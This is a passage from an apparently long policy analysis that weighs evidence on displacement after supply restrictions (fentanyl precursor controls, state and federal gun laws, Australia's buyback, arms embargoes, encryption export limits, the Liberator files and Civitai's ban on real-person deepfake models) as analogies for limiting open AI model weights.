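In September, Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) challenged this account in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*. Rosalie Pacula, one of the economists behind the first OxyContin study, was a co-author. They first checked whether deaths increased while purity was rising, as they should have if purer fentanyl kills more people. According to the DEA's series, purity doubled between July 2022 and September 2023, then more than halved by September 2024. Monthly fentanyl death rates changed as follows:

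| Region | While purity doubled | While purity more than halved |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20% | −49% |
| Midwest | −45% | −47% |
| South | −15% | −46% |
| West | +9% | −44% |

The second column fits a supply shock well, but the first fits only in the West. Purity and deaths could also have fallen together without being related, so Dasgupta and colleagues compared deaths with two measures that cannot cause overdoses. Overdose deaths had a correlation of 0.63 with inflation and −0.73 with consumer confidence, both stronger than the 0.37 that Vangelov and colleagues reported for purity. After Dasgupta and colleagues removed shared trends, purity was significantly related to deaths only in the Northeast and Midwest, and only while purity and deaths were both falling.

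They also found that in 2023 and 2024 the DEA concentrated on testing large wholesale seizures, which tend to be purer than what people buy on the street, so some of the apparent rise in purity may not be real. This weakens the original paper's evidence, but it also weakens the test against it, because deaths would not be expected to follow a rise that existed only in the sample. The test also had just 12 to 15 months of data for each period and used a single national purity figure for all four regions. In British Columbia, where researchers had local measurements from drug-checking services, higher fentanyl concentrations were associated with more deaths, though the strength of the link varied greatly between districts.

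Timing is a more serious problem for the supply-shock account. Deaths peaked as early as 2021 in some states, and in Toronto they had passed their peak while fentanyl was still as pure as before. A shock in 2023 cannot explain those declines, although it could have accelerated them.

Several other changes could have reduced deaths. Fewer people may have been at risk. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* cites survey estimates that the number of Americans with an opioid use disorder fell from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019, and a model published in 2022 that predicted opioid deaths would peak in 2023. The forecast is impressive because the modelers could not have known about a later shortage. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* raises the possibility that many of the people at highest risk had already died. Dasgupta and colleagues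 add wider access to treatment and to the overdose-reversal drug naloxone, a shift from injecting to smoking, and new sedatives in the drug supply that may have led people to use less.

These factors explain a gradual decline better than a sudden one. Opioid deaths fell only slightly, from 81,250 in 2022 to 79,002 in 2023, then dropped to 53,772 in 2024, according to official counts cited in *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions*. A supply shock on top of a slower decline would fit that pattern, but how much each contributed is unknown. It is less certain that Chinese controls caused the shock than that a shock occurred, and Vangelov and colleagues say only that the controls "possibly" caused it.

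If a supply shock accounted for even a third of the fall in deaths in 2024, it prevented about 8,400 deaths that year. It would still have prevented those deaths even if producers found other ingredients in 2027 and restored the supply completely. According to Driscoll, earlier controls on ingredients often had only brief effects, but this decline has already lasted longer than experts expected.

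### How drug use responds to price

Dependent users do cut back when drug prices rise. *Can Price Get the Monkey Off Our Back?* (Gallet, 2014) pooled 462 estimates of the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs. Demand for marijuana responded less to price than demand for cocaine or heroin did. The estimates also depended on whether researchers measured the short-run or long-run response.

The 1995 shutdown gives a rough estimate of how drug use responds to a sudden price increase. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent when the price tripled, which implies an elasticity of about 0.7. If that price was for a gram of the diluted drug, the price of a pure gram rose more than thirteenfold and the elasticity was about 0.3. Either way, use fell by a smaller proportion than the price rose.

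Demand usually responds more to price over years than over months. Someone dependent on a drug this month will probably still be dependent next month, but a high price can discourage new users and give existing ones a reason to seek treatment. Dobkin and colleagues suggest that a modest shortage may mostly affect the least addicted users, who are also the least involved in crime. If so, harm would fall less than use.

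Suppliers also respond more over time, and their response often grows more than buyers' does. In an invented example, unrestricted suppliers hold half the market. In the first few months, their supply elasticity is 0.4 and the demand elasticity is 0.3, so the displacement share, d, is 0.4. After two years, supply elasticity has risen to 4 because producers have found new ingredients, while demand elasticity has only doubled to 0.6, so d is 0.77. Methamphetamine followed a similar course after 1995.

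Elasticities also depend on how one defines the product. Demand for crushable OxyContin was quite elastic where heroin was easy to buy, because users could switch to it. Demand for opioids in general was probably much less elastic. The formula for d counts everyone who leaves a market as having quit, so if the market is OxyContin alone, a person who switches to heroin counts as a success. An estimate for open weights could have the same flaw if it counted only switches to other open models.

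## Gun laws across borders and arms embargoes

A gun law covers only the territory of the government that passes it, so a rifle banned in one place may be on open sale an hour's drive away. Cocaine, by contrast, is illegal nearly everywhere, so traffickers have to hide wherever they go. An American limit on open weights would leave a gap like the one in gun laws, because it would not cover developers in other countries.

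### Guns that cross American state lines

When American police recover a gun from a crime, federal officials can often trace it to the shop that first sold it. Knight (2013), in *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities*, used these traces to map the flow of crime guns between states. Guns tended to move from states with weak laws to states with strict ones, and more moved between states that were close together. According to Brown University (2011), the largest flow was from Indiana to Illinois, where police recovered more than 1,000 guns from Indiana in 2009. Indiana has relatively weak laws and is next to Chicago.

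*Firearm laws and illegal firearm flow between US states* (2020) reports that adjacent states exchanged about 2.5 times as many crime guns as other pairs, and that each additional 1,000 kilometres between states cut transfers by 65 percent. But distance does not stop the trade, since New York's largest outside sources in Knight's data were Florida, Georgia and Virginia, none of which borders it.

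A trace shows where a gun came from, but not what its owner would have done under a different law. Chicago would get some guns from Indiana even if Illinois had no special rules. Estimating the displacement share, d, requires knowing how many local guns the Illinois laws kept from criminals and how many additional guns arrived from Indiana in response. Knight's work offers a partial substitute. The fraction of crimes involving a gun tends to be higher in states more exposed to weak laws elsewhere, which suggests that guns from other states increase gun crime rather than just replace local guns. States differ in many other ways, though, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

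Many crime guns are also old. Vital City's *New York's Iron Pipeline Problem* reports that guns traced in New York in 2019 had left the shop an average of 11.75 years before police recovered them. By 2022 the average had fallen to 8.95 years, which may indicate more trafficking. Even so, a law that stopped every suspicious sale today would not affect the guns that shops sold over the past decade.

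### When the federal ban on assault weapons lapsed

In September 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic weapons, including rifles in the AK and AR-15 series. The law expired automatically in September 2004. These rifles then became legal to sell in Texas, Arizona and New Mexico, but not in California, which had kept the ban it passed in 1989.

In *Cross-Border Spillover*, Dube, Dube and García-Ponce (2013) used this difference to study violence in Mexico from 2002 to 2006. They compared Mexican municipalities near crossings into the three states where the law changed with municipalities near crossings into California, where it did not. A cartel war or an economic slump along the whole border should have affected both groups. Congress had also set the expiry date a decade earlier, so violence in Mexico could not have caused the change.

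After the ban lapsed, homicides rose 60 percent more in municipalities at the non-California crossings than in those 100 miles away. Dube and colleagues estimate that the lapse led to about 238 more deaths a year within 100 miles of the border, or 21 percent of all homicides there. Killings jumped in the first full quarter after the ban ended. The Mexican army seized more rifles near the affected crossings but not significantly more handguns, and neither suicides nor killings without guns rose similarly.

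The study's weak point is its small comparison group, since only three of the 38 Mexican municipalities along the border adjoin California. Among the 106 municipalities within 100 miles of a crossing, the average distance was 57 miles to the nearest crossing of any kind and 60 miles to the nearest one outside California. The two distances differ much only near California, so the result depends heavily on a few places. If the Tijuana cartel's territory happened to stay calm in 2005 for local reasons, the study's estimate of deaths caused by the gun law would be too high. However, the results held when the researchers dropped the municipalities closest to each of the other three states.

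If the estimate is roughly right, Mexican traffickers did not fully replace the rifles they lost to the American ban while it was in force. They could have bought rifles in Central America before 2004, but if they had made up the whole shortage that way, the end of the ban would have changed little. Traffickers near California could also have bought from Arizona after 2004, but they seem to have done so only in part.

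Smuggling costs help explain why. Couriers drive guns through the main crossings one to three at a time to avoid attention. Different cartels control different crossings, so buyers from Tijuana would have had to enter a rival's territory to use a crossing in Arizona or Texas. Dube and colleagues cite profit margins of 300 to 500 percent on guns sold across the border, and similar premiums for guns bought in Georgia or Virginia and resold illegally in New York. In 2001 a handgun that cost $125 in San Diego sold for three times as much in Tijuana and for $500 or more further south. Smugglers were willing to replace the missing supply, but at a price some buyers would not have paid.

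Mexico's own gun laws were less effective. The country has one legal gun shop, run by the defence ministry, while the four American border states had 7,240 licensed outlets in 2010. Around 90 percent of the guns that Mexico submitted for tracing as of 2006 came from the United States. Mexico submitted only about a quarter of the guns it seized, and probably not a random sample, so the true share may be lower, but the United States was still a very large supplier.

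The harm from additional rifles also depended on who received them. Dube and colleagues found larger effects where local elections had become more competitive, apparently because changes of government had disrupted old bargains between cartels and mayors. They estimated that the end of the ban would have caused 118 additional homicides a year if every municipality had average electoral competition, and 444 if every one were a standard deviation above average. The hazard ratio, k, therefore depends on the buyers' circumstances as well as the product.

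### Old guns delay the effect of a new law

Dube and colleagues found no significant change in killings in Mexico after the American ban began in 1994, although a fall might be expected if ending the ban increased them. The estimates are imprecise, but with the fullest set of controls the margin of error just excludes a fall as large as the rise after the ban ended.

They attribute most of the difference to politics. In the early 1990s one party still dominated Mexico, its mayors had stable arrangements with the traffickers, and cartels had less reason to fight. They also point out that guns are durable. Opening the supply can add thousands of rifles within months, but closing it does not remove the existing ones. They warn that a new American ban might therefore not reduce crime in Mexico quickly, since the stockpile would shrink only as guns wore out or the authorities seized them.

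Rifles that a cartel had before a ban delay the ban's benefit, as do models downloaded before a restriction, but neither is a case of displacement. Researchers who look only at the first two years after a ban could easily conclude that smugglers had replaced the lost supply when traffickers were still using their old rifles. Downloaded files don't wear out, unlike rifles, which rust, break and run out of ammunition.

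### Australia's ban and buyback

Australia tried to reduce the number of guns people already owned. In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. The federal government then persuaded every state and territory to ban semi-automatic rifles and semi-automatic and pump-action shotguns, and to buy the banned guns from their owners at market prices. The new rules also required registration, a valid reason for owning a gun and a 28-day wait before buying one.

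In Australia's buyback, owners handed in about 650,000 guns, roughly a fifth of the national stock. The country had imported about 50,000 guns a year in the three years before 1996. At that rate, an import ban alone would have taken about 13 years to keep out as many guns as the buyback removed.

Leigh and Neill (2010), in *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?*, tested whether gun deaths fell most in the Australian states and territories that gave up the most guns. The number surrendered ranged from 1,698 per 100,000 people in the Australian Capital Territory to 7,302 in Tasmania. Leigh and Neill estimate that withdrawing 3,500 guns per 100,000 people, about the national average, cut the firearm suicide rate by almost 80 percent. The estimate for firearm homicide was similar in size but much less precise. Deaths by other methods did not change significantly.

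The 80 percent figure is probably too high. Firearm suicides fell by 65 percent nationally between 1995 and 2006, from 2.2 to 0.8 per 100,000 people. If the buyback had reduced them by 80 percent, they would have risen without it, but they had been declining since about 1988. The study also had only eight states and territories to compare. States with more guns tended to have weaker laws before the reforms, so the estimate covers all the reforms, not just the buyback.

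Some people could have switched to other guns. The reforms applied mainly to rifles and shotguns, which makes it possible to look for a move to handguns. Leigh and Neill give these numbers of deaths for the six years from 1990 to 1995 and the six from 1998 to 2003:

| Deaths | 1990–95 | 1998–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides with rifles or shotguns | 1,891 | 998 | −893 |
| Suicides with handguns | 118 | 153 | +35 |
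| Homicides with rifles or shotguns | 242 | 112 | −130 |
| Homicides with handguns | 34 | 64 | +30 |

If the reforms caused all of these changes, handgun suicides replaced 4 percent of long-gun suicides, and handgun homicides replaced 23 percent of long-gun homicides. These values for d are rough because the records do not identify the type of gun in many other deaths. Australia already restricted handguns tightly, which made switching to them harder. Someone planning a murder would also have more reason to find an illegal handgun than a farmer in a suicidal crisis would.

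Switching from guns to other methods is harder to rule out. Non-firearm suicides rose between 1996 and 1998, which Baker and McPhedran (2007) treated as possible evidence of substitution. Guns accounted for a minority of Australian suicides, so even complete substitution would have raised non-firearm suicides by a fairly small percentage. But suicide attempts with guns are more often fatal than attempts by most other methods. For people who switched, k was therefore probably below 1, and the reforms could have saved lives even if the number of attempts stayed the same.

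### The dispute over earlier trends

Most of the argument about Australia's gun reforms is over how far firearm deaths would have fallen without them. In *Association between gun law reforms and intentional firearm deaths in Australia, 1979-2013*, Chapman, Alpers and Jones (2016) compared the years before and after the reforms. The average rate of firearm deaths fell from 3.6 per 100,000 people in 1979–96 to 1.2 in 1997–2013, according to Pacific Standard's *Australian Example Suggests Gun Laws Work*. Some of that fall continued the earlier trend, so the rate of decline is a more useful comparison. It went from 3 percent a year before the reforms to 5 percent afterwards, according to Honest History's *Australia’s gun laws stopped mass shootings and reduced homicides, study finds* (2016).

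Over the same period, suicides and homicides without guns went from rising by 2.1 percent a year to falling by 1.4 percent. Chapman and his co-authors concluded that people had not moved to other methods. The figures also weaken the case that the gun laws caused the faster decline in gun deaths, because the trend in other deaths improved by more, 3.5 percentage points against 2. Something besides gun control must have reduced suicide or homicide after 1996, and it may well have reduced gun deaths too. HCPLive's *Lesson from Down Under* notes that the researchers could not determine whether the reforms caused the wider fall in firearm deaths.

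The researchers were more confident about mass shootings. Australia had 13 in the 18 years before the ban and none from 1997 to May 2016, when the study ended. Events this rare can cluster by chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a long gap after such frequent shootings.

Lee and Suardi (2010), however, looked for a break in the same national series in 1997 and found none. The criminologist Gary Kleck published a critique of the 2016 study, and Chapman and his co-authors replied. A single national series cannot settle whether the reforms reduced deaths, because it offers no comparison with places that didn't adopt them. Leigh and Neill's comparison of states handles this problem better, and their main conclusions held when they allowed for a separate trend in each state and a change of direction in 1988. The evidence that the reforms reduced firearm suicide is reasonably strong,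 but it is weaker for homicide.

Guns were unusually hard to replace in Australia. The country has no land borders and no manufacturers that make guns for its retail market, so new guns had to come by sea or air. After the buyback, imports fell to about 30,000 a year. Leigh and Neill calculate that the stock of guns would have taken around 20 years to recover, even if every imported gun had gone to a civilian and none had worn out. The law was also uniform nationwide, so owners could not replace a banned rifle by buying one in another state.

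Buybacks in American cities, by contrast, are voluntary and small, and a seller can use the money to buy another gun. *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* found no evidence that they reduce gun crime, and ruled out a fall of more than 1.1 percent in the year after a buyback.

### Who sells to a country under embargo

Arms embargoes test the displacement argument more directly, because some manufacturers obey them and others may not. A United Nations embargo forbids all member states to sell weapons to a country, usually one at war. Each government enforces the embargo on its own companies, and the UN committees that investigate violations depend on those governments for information. Confirmed cases are therefore scarce and often disputed. In 2005, for example, the UN accused Rwanda and Uganda of routinely breaking an embargo on the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo, and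 both denied it (Bove and Bohmelt, 2021, *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes*).

In *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade*, DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2010) used share prices to look for violations of arms embargoes. If fighting suddenly intensifies in a country under embargo, a manufacturer that obeys the embargo loses slightly, because legal sales there now look further off. A manufacturer that sells there illegally gains, because its customers need more weapons. If investors know which kind of company they own, its share price should fall or rise accordingly, even if no shipment ever becomes public.

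In a 2009 draft, DellaVigna and La Ferrara applied this test to 153 listed arms companies and eight countries, including Angola, Liberia, Sudan and the former Yugoslavia. They identified 18 unexpected events, such as the outbreak of fighting or a ceasefire, and measured each company's return over three days after removing the wider market's movement. They grouped the companies by how corrupt their home countries were.

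When conflict intensified in countries under embargo, shares fell by an average of 0.42 percent for companies based in low-corruption countries and rose by 0.73 percent for those in high-corruption ones. Peace had the opposite effects. Shares of companies from high-corruption countries moved in the predicted direction in 13 of the 18 events, which would happen by chance about 5 percent of the time. The reactions were larger among small companies, for which a few illegal contracts would matter more. Similar events in countries without an embargo produced no such difference, so the pattern is unlikely to come from investors in corrupt countries responding more favorably to war in general.

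These results fit the claim that less scrupulous suppliers move in when others withdraw. But they also show that the embargoes had some effect, since the companies in low-corruption countries would not have lost value if they had been selling despite the embargoes. DellaVigna and La Ferrara estimate illegal profits of $1 million to $3 million a year for the median company, and hundreds of millions per conflict for the whole industry. The calculation assumes that only a limited number of companies can enter the illegal trade, which is plausible given the legal risk and the difficulty of delivery, but the share prices are not a test of that assumption.

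The method also depends on investors knowing about secret sales, and it cannot distinguish a company that ships weapons itself from one that sells to a middleman. It shows an average difference between groups of companies, so some companies in low-corruption countries may also break embargoes. It does not measure d, because nobody knows how many weapons the companies that obeyed the embargoes would otherwise have sold.

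A rifle from a company that ignores an embargo is about as dangerous as one from a company that respects it, so k may be close to 1. In that case, the embargo would reduce harm unless other suppliers replaced every rifle it blocked. But smugglers could raise k by selling to militias that legal exporters would have refused.

### What a Kalashnikov costs

Weapon prices also indicate how easily outside suppliers can fill a gap. For *Weaponomics* (2007), Killicoat collected prices of Kalashnikov assault rifles from journalists and field reports around the world. The rifle's basic design has hardly changed since 1947, so price differences should mostly reflect local markets, as Small Arms Survey's *What Price the Kalashnikov?* (2007) explains. The data are rough because the reports do not always specify the rifle's condition or who was buying it.

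Killicoat found that Kalashnikov prices depended consistently on how hard it was to trade illegally across and within borders. The rifles were on average more than $200 cheaper in Africa than elsewhere. Salon's *How is an AK-47 like a QWERTY keyboard?* (2007) reports that he attributed this mainly to porous borders. In Western Europe the price was $990, according to Prospect Journal's *How Much for a Kalashnikov?* (2011). An earlier version of the study, Killicoat (2006), also reports that weapons are cheaper where neighbouring countries spend more on their armed forces, perhaps because guns leak out of military stores. The collapse of the Soviet Union affected prices less than was believed by the many people who blame it for flooding the world with rifles.

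Even with a large global supply, rifle prices stay high where borders are hard to cross, and some would-be buyers there presumably go without. Killicoat's prices are not enough to estimate how many, because there are no matching sales records.

Guns can still accumulate. According to Prospect Journal, there are 100 million Kalashnikov-family rifles, and only a tenth came from Soviet factories or licensed makers. The rest are unlicensed local copies. In one Kenyan town, the price of a rifle fell from 15 cows in 1986 to four in 2005. If a government restricts sales after two decades of this, its rule does not cover the large stock of guns already in circulation.

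### Where controls held

Controls worked best where there were few other sources. Australia's reforms left the unrestricted suppliers' share of the market (s in the formula for d) near zero, whereas a city buyback in the United States leaves it near 1. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose demand elasticity is 0.5 in both places. If s is 0.05 and supply elasticity is 1, d is 0.09. If s is 0.9 and supply elasticity is 4, d is 0.88. The contrast between these two cases is about as wide as the one between Australia and an American city.

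When transport is costly, suppliers respond less to rising prices, because each additional gun needs another risky journey. Transport costs did not stop guns from reaching New York or northern Mexico, but they raised the price of those guns and kept some of the trade local. These costs limit only the movement of physical goods, since a design file for a printed gun can be sent across a border for free.

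Similar rules in neighbouring jurisdictions reduce s directly. Illinois cannot change Indiana's law, and Knight's results imply that federal rules would benefit states whose neighbours have weaker gun laws. Australia's states removed such differences by adopting the same restrictions together. But written rules alone are not enough. UN embargoes bind every member state equally, yet DellaVigna and La Ferrara's results suggest that companies obeyed them mainly where governments were less corrupt.

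## Controls on copyable files: encryption, printed-gun designs and deepfake models

Someone who has a file can give copies to a million people and still have it, whereas a smuggler has to make another trip to deliver a second rifle. Governments and companies have nevertheless tried to restrict encryption software, designs for printed guns and models that make fake pictures of real people. Deepfake models are themselves model weights, although they are small and cheap to make.

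### American limits on encryption exports

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a number, and each added bit doubles how many keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which a determined attacker in the 1990s could search. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and nobody can search all the values of a 128-bit key.

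Americans could buy strong encryption at home, but before 1996 companies needed the State Department's permission to export products with keys longer than 40 bits, which were on the US Munitions List. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* describes how the Clinton administration then moved non-military products to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit software if they submitted a plan for products with key recovery, which lets someone other than the user retrieve the key. New rules in January 2000 made exporting much simpler. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), officials still reviewed products before sale and could examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments.

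Critics of the controls argued that foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used algorithms with keys much longer than 56 bits. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the research, but anyone could check the public list of products.

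*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the 1999 survey when governments were considering mandatory "backdoors", hidden ways for officials to read encrypted data. It found 546 foreign encryption products. It also said the 1999 survey had shown that export limits did nothing to reduce the worldwide availability of encryption, but that survey had shown only that many foreign products existed. Measuring displacement would require knowing how many foreign products would have existed without the limits, and how many people used these products.

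### Would foreign encryption have appeared anyway?

Some of the foreign encryption industry clearly grew because of the controls. The German company Brokat, founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in the export versions of American browsers. A federal advisory committee reported in 1998 that Brokat had half of the European internet banking market. Hoffman and colleagues also found that some American companies had financed foreign encryption firms or bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad, where export rules were looser.

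Other causes would have encouraged foreign development even without controls. The internet was growing quickly, and banks everywhere needed to protect transactions. Wolfe (1998), in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, expected foreign development to increase as American patents on strong algorithms expired. Foreign researchers were already capable. When the US government invited designs for a new encryption standard in 1997, ten of the 15 candidates came from abroad.

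The surveys allow a rough check that neither team made. Hoffman and colleagues reported an earlier count, from December 1997, that also included American products.

| Count | American products | Foreign products | Foreign share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 963 | 656 | 41% |
| May 1999 | Not updated | 805 | Unknown |
| February 2016 | 304 | 546 | 63% |

If the controls had been the main reason for foreign development, the foreign share should have fallen after 2000, but it rose by 22 percentage points. This is weak evidence, because the researchers searched in different ways and no count was complete, but it favours the view that most foreign products would have appeared anyway. Companies that started under the controls are unlikely to explain the high foreign share, because Schneier and colleagues found very few of the 1999 products still on the market.

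A count of products is also a poor measure of use, because a free program with ten users counts as much as a browser with fifty million. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found that American software still dominated world markets. Where strong encryption was not available, foreign customers mostly used the American products. The Irish company Baltimore Technologies sold an add-on that strengthened the encryption in exported browsers, a product that made sense only because so many people had the weak version. A bank had reason to buy the add-on, but most people probably used whatever came with the browser. The limits therefore affected a great many users even though a strong alternative was easy to buy.

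### Was foreign encryption weaker?

Hoffman's team had bought or downloaded many foreign products over the years and judged their average quality comparable to that of American ones. The 2016 survey reached the same conclusion from marketing materials, which are poor evidence because a company with badly written software will advertise the same standard algorithms as everyone else. The 1996 government study mentioned foreign products that might be less secure than advertised. It also found that customers could not detect this and sometimes chose those products over American ones that were known to be weak.

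For encryption, the hazard ratio k depends on whose harm one counts. A bank was worse off with a badly made foreign product than with a good American one, but an intelligence agency that wanted to read foreign messages would have preferred the bad product. If the controls were meant to preserve that access, a careless foreign supplier made the replacement less harmful for the government, so k was below 1. The usual displacement argument about open weights assumes that carelessness raises k, which is generally true when the danger is an accident or misuse by customers, but the encryption case shows that one has to specify the harm first.

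Schneier and colleagues expected a backdoor law to catch only criminals who were too ignorant or lazy to switch products, and thought those people would make other mistakes anyway. Their argument is persuasive for a well-organised terrorist group but less so for ordinary crime, where ignorance and laziness are common. The survey had no data on how many criminals would switch.

Developers could move as easily as users. The encrypted communications company Silent Circle moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014. The same year, the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a popular disk-encryption program, abandoned it, and programmers in France, Germany and Tanzania continued with their own versions. This required both TrueCrypt's published code and people willing to maintain it.

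### The printed-gun files

On 5 May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group led by the law student Cody Wilson, published the design of the Liberator, a plastic pistol that people could make largely on a 3D printer. The group posted it on DEFCAD, a site it had created to host designs that Thingiverse, a site for sharing printable objects, had banned.

Three days later the State Department sent Wilson a letter telling him to take down the Liberator and nine other files. *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited* reports that the letter relied on the same arms-export law that had covered encryption. Wilson complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days. Motherboard reported that Wilson told Forbes that removing the data from all public access "might be an impossible standard". The files soon appeared on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site outside the State Department's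 jurisdiction. Prindle, writing for Digital Trends, counted more than 2,000 "seeds" there, or computers offering a complete copy.

Copies on The Pirate Bay replaced the files within a few days at most, and they were identical to the originals. The first 100,000 downloads were not part of this replacement supply.

The legal dispute lasted much longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes First Amendment challenges to the encryption rules, and the Digital Media Law Project's *3D Printed Guns and the First Amendment* identifies the same issue in the Liberator case. Defense Distributed sued in 2015, and in 2016 a federal appeals court declined to suspend the rule while the case continued. The State Department settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states sued and a judge in Seattle blocked the change. In 2020 the government tried to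 transfer control of most of these designs to the Commerce Department, and in 2021 an appeals court lifted an injunction against the transfer. The Commerce rule still required a licence to post ready-to-print gun files online. Anyone who looked for the Liberator files could find them throughout these eight years.

Criminals have since used printed guns, but not on a scale that matches the downloads. The man who killed two people in Halle, Germany, in 2019 had homemade guns, some with printed parts, and several of them jammed. When American police arrested a suspect in the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024, they reported finding a partly printed pistol. The threat is therefore real, but it is unclear from these cases how much the 2013 release contributed, because enthusiasts later published many better designs. American police figures also tend to group printed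 guns with other homemade guns, many of them assembled from kits.

Someone who downloads a printed-gun design still needs a printer, other materials, some skill and a reason not to get a gun in an easier way. Most Americans can buy a better gun in a shop, so the files probably add more risk in countries such as Australia, where guns are hard to get. The State Department could do nothing about the copies, but the work needed to make a gun from them limited their use.

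### Models of real people on Civitai

An adapter is a small file of weights added to an image model to help it produce a good likeness of a subject it may not depict well on its own, such as a particular actress. Civitai, an American site where people share image models and adapters, became the main source of adapters for depicting real people. Users often made sexual pictures with them, nearly always of women and without their consent.

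*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Uploads rose to almost 2,400 in December 2024. The researchers looked more closely at about 2,000 such models on Civitai and Hugging Face, and 96 percent depicted women. Fewer than 200 of these were on Hugging Face, so there was little alternative supply there before the ban.

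A small group made many of the celebrity models. The models came from 2,804 accounts, of which one had uploaded 975 and about half had uploaded only one. Tips for all of them came to about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model, so money was not the main attraction. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reports that Civitai also offered status, including a leaderboard for people who made celebrity models. Civitai also let users pay others to make things for them. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025 and found 323 for deepfakes of real people. A small number of users made a disproportionate share of them.

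In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. It cited new laws in the United States and Europe, but the more immediate pressure came from card payment processors. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the change would make it significantly harder to create images of real people, "at least temporarily".

Civitai gave uploaders a short grace period before it removed their models. Users had begun organising an archive on Discord earlier that month, when Civitai said payment processors were forcing it to change its policies. Some of them shared software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. The warning shortened the delay before replacements appeared, as it had for Reddit forums whose members prepared new sites before they lost the old ones.

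### How many models survived

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. This is more than Hawkins and colleagues had counted, presumably because users kept uploading until the ban and did not tag every model. The reporter got a list of deleted models from Wagner and Cetinic, looked them up on a website the archivists had built, and found over 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

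At least a tenth of the deleted models were available again within about two months. The true share was probably higher, because this check found only copies that one archive had indexed on one platform. Nobody knows how many of the other 45,000 disappeared completely, but some must still be on the computers of people who downloaded them.

The number of files is also a poor guide to how many people can get what they want. The 100 most popular celebrity models listed by Hawkins and colleagues were downloaded 1.4 million times in total. They made up 0.3 percent of the models but almost 10 percent of downloads. Archivists would naturally save popular models first, so the surviving tenth may have met far more than a tenth of the old demand.

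### What Hugging Face did next

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions in July 2025. Its policy banned sexual content made without consent, but the uploaders had given the models names such as "Test model", so a moderator could not easily see whom they depicted. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some of the models and left others after Transformer sent it a list of links later that month. Hugging Face did not ban the most prolific uploaders, although one of them mentioned the archive project in a public profile.

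Eleven months later, in June 2026, most of the accounts still existed, but some or all of their content was gone. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* also found one user with more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of political figures, including members of Congress. None of the adapters it found had an age check. So Hugging Face was removing models when journalists pointed them out, but had not stopped people from posting more.

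Opponents of restriction predict this kind of move to a less careful host. But Civitai was not very careful before the ban, having hosted tens of thousands of models of real people. It prohibited sexual pictures of real people on the site itself, and it reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child sexual abuse material. Neither host could control what people did with an adapter after downloading it. A re-uploaded adapter is the same file, so changing hosts does not make each use more harmful, but it could affect who finds the file and how long it stays up.

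### Did people make fewer deepfakes?

No study isolates how Civitai's ban affected use. The closest evidence is *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which examines two events just before the ban. On 28 April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including fake ones, without their consent. A week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for deepfake pornography, shut down after a service provider dropped it. MrDeepfakes had opened a week after Reddit banned a deepfake community in 2018.

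Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked three other sites until the end of September. For each deepfake section, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site that had followed a similar trend before the events. The estimated effect is the gap between the section and its control after the events.

| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank among sections tested |
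|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

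The rank measures how unusual the change was. The researchers repeated the calculation for sections unrelated to deepfakes, and a rank of first means that none of those departed as far from its own control. The 4chan comparison included only ten sections, so a rank of first would happen by chance one time in ten.

Activity on these sites did not fall over the period, which includes the first four months after Civitai's ban. But restrictions may not have caused all of the rise. AI tools for making images and video were improving quickly, which would increase posting in the deepfake sections without affecting the other kinds of pornography in the control. On Website A, the rise began in March, before either event. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users were anticipating the American law or reacting to new British rules, but better software would also explain it. On Website B, people may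 have started using a different tag.

The study also doesn't estimate how much activity MrDeepfakes would have had if it had stayed open, so it is impossible to calculate the displacement share, d. The results rule out a large fall in activity on the three surviving sites, but they are consistent with anything from partial displacement to an overall increase.

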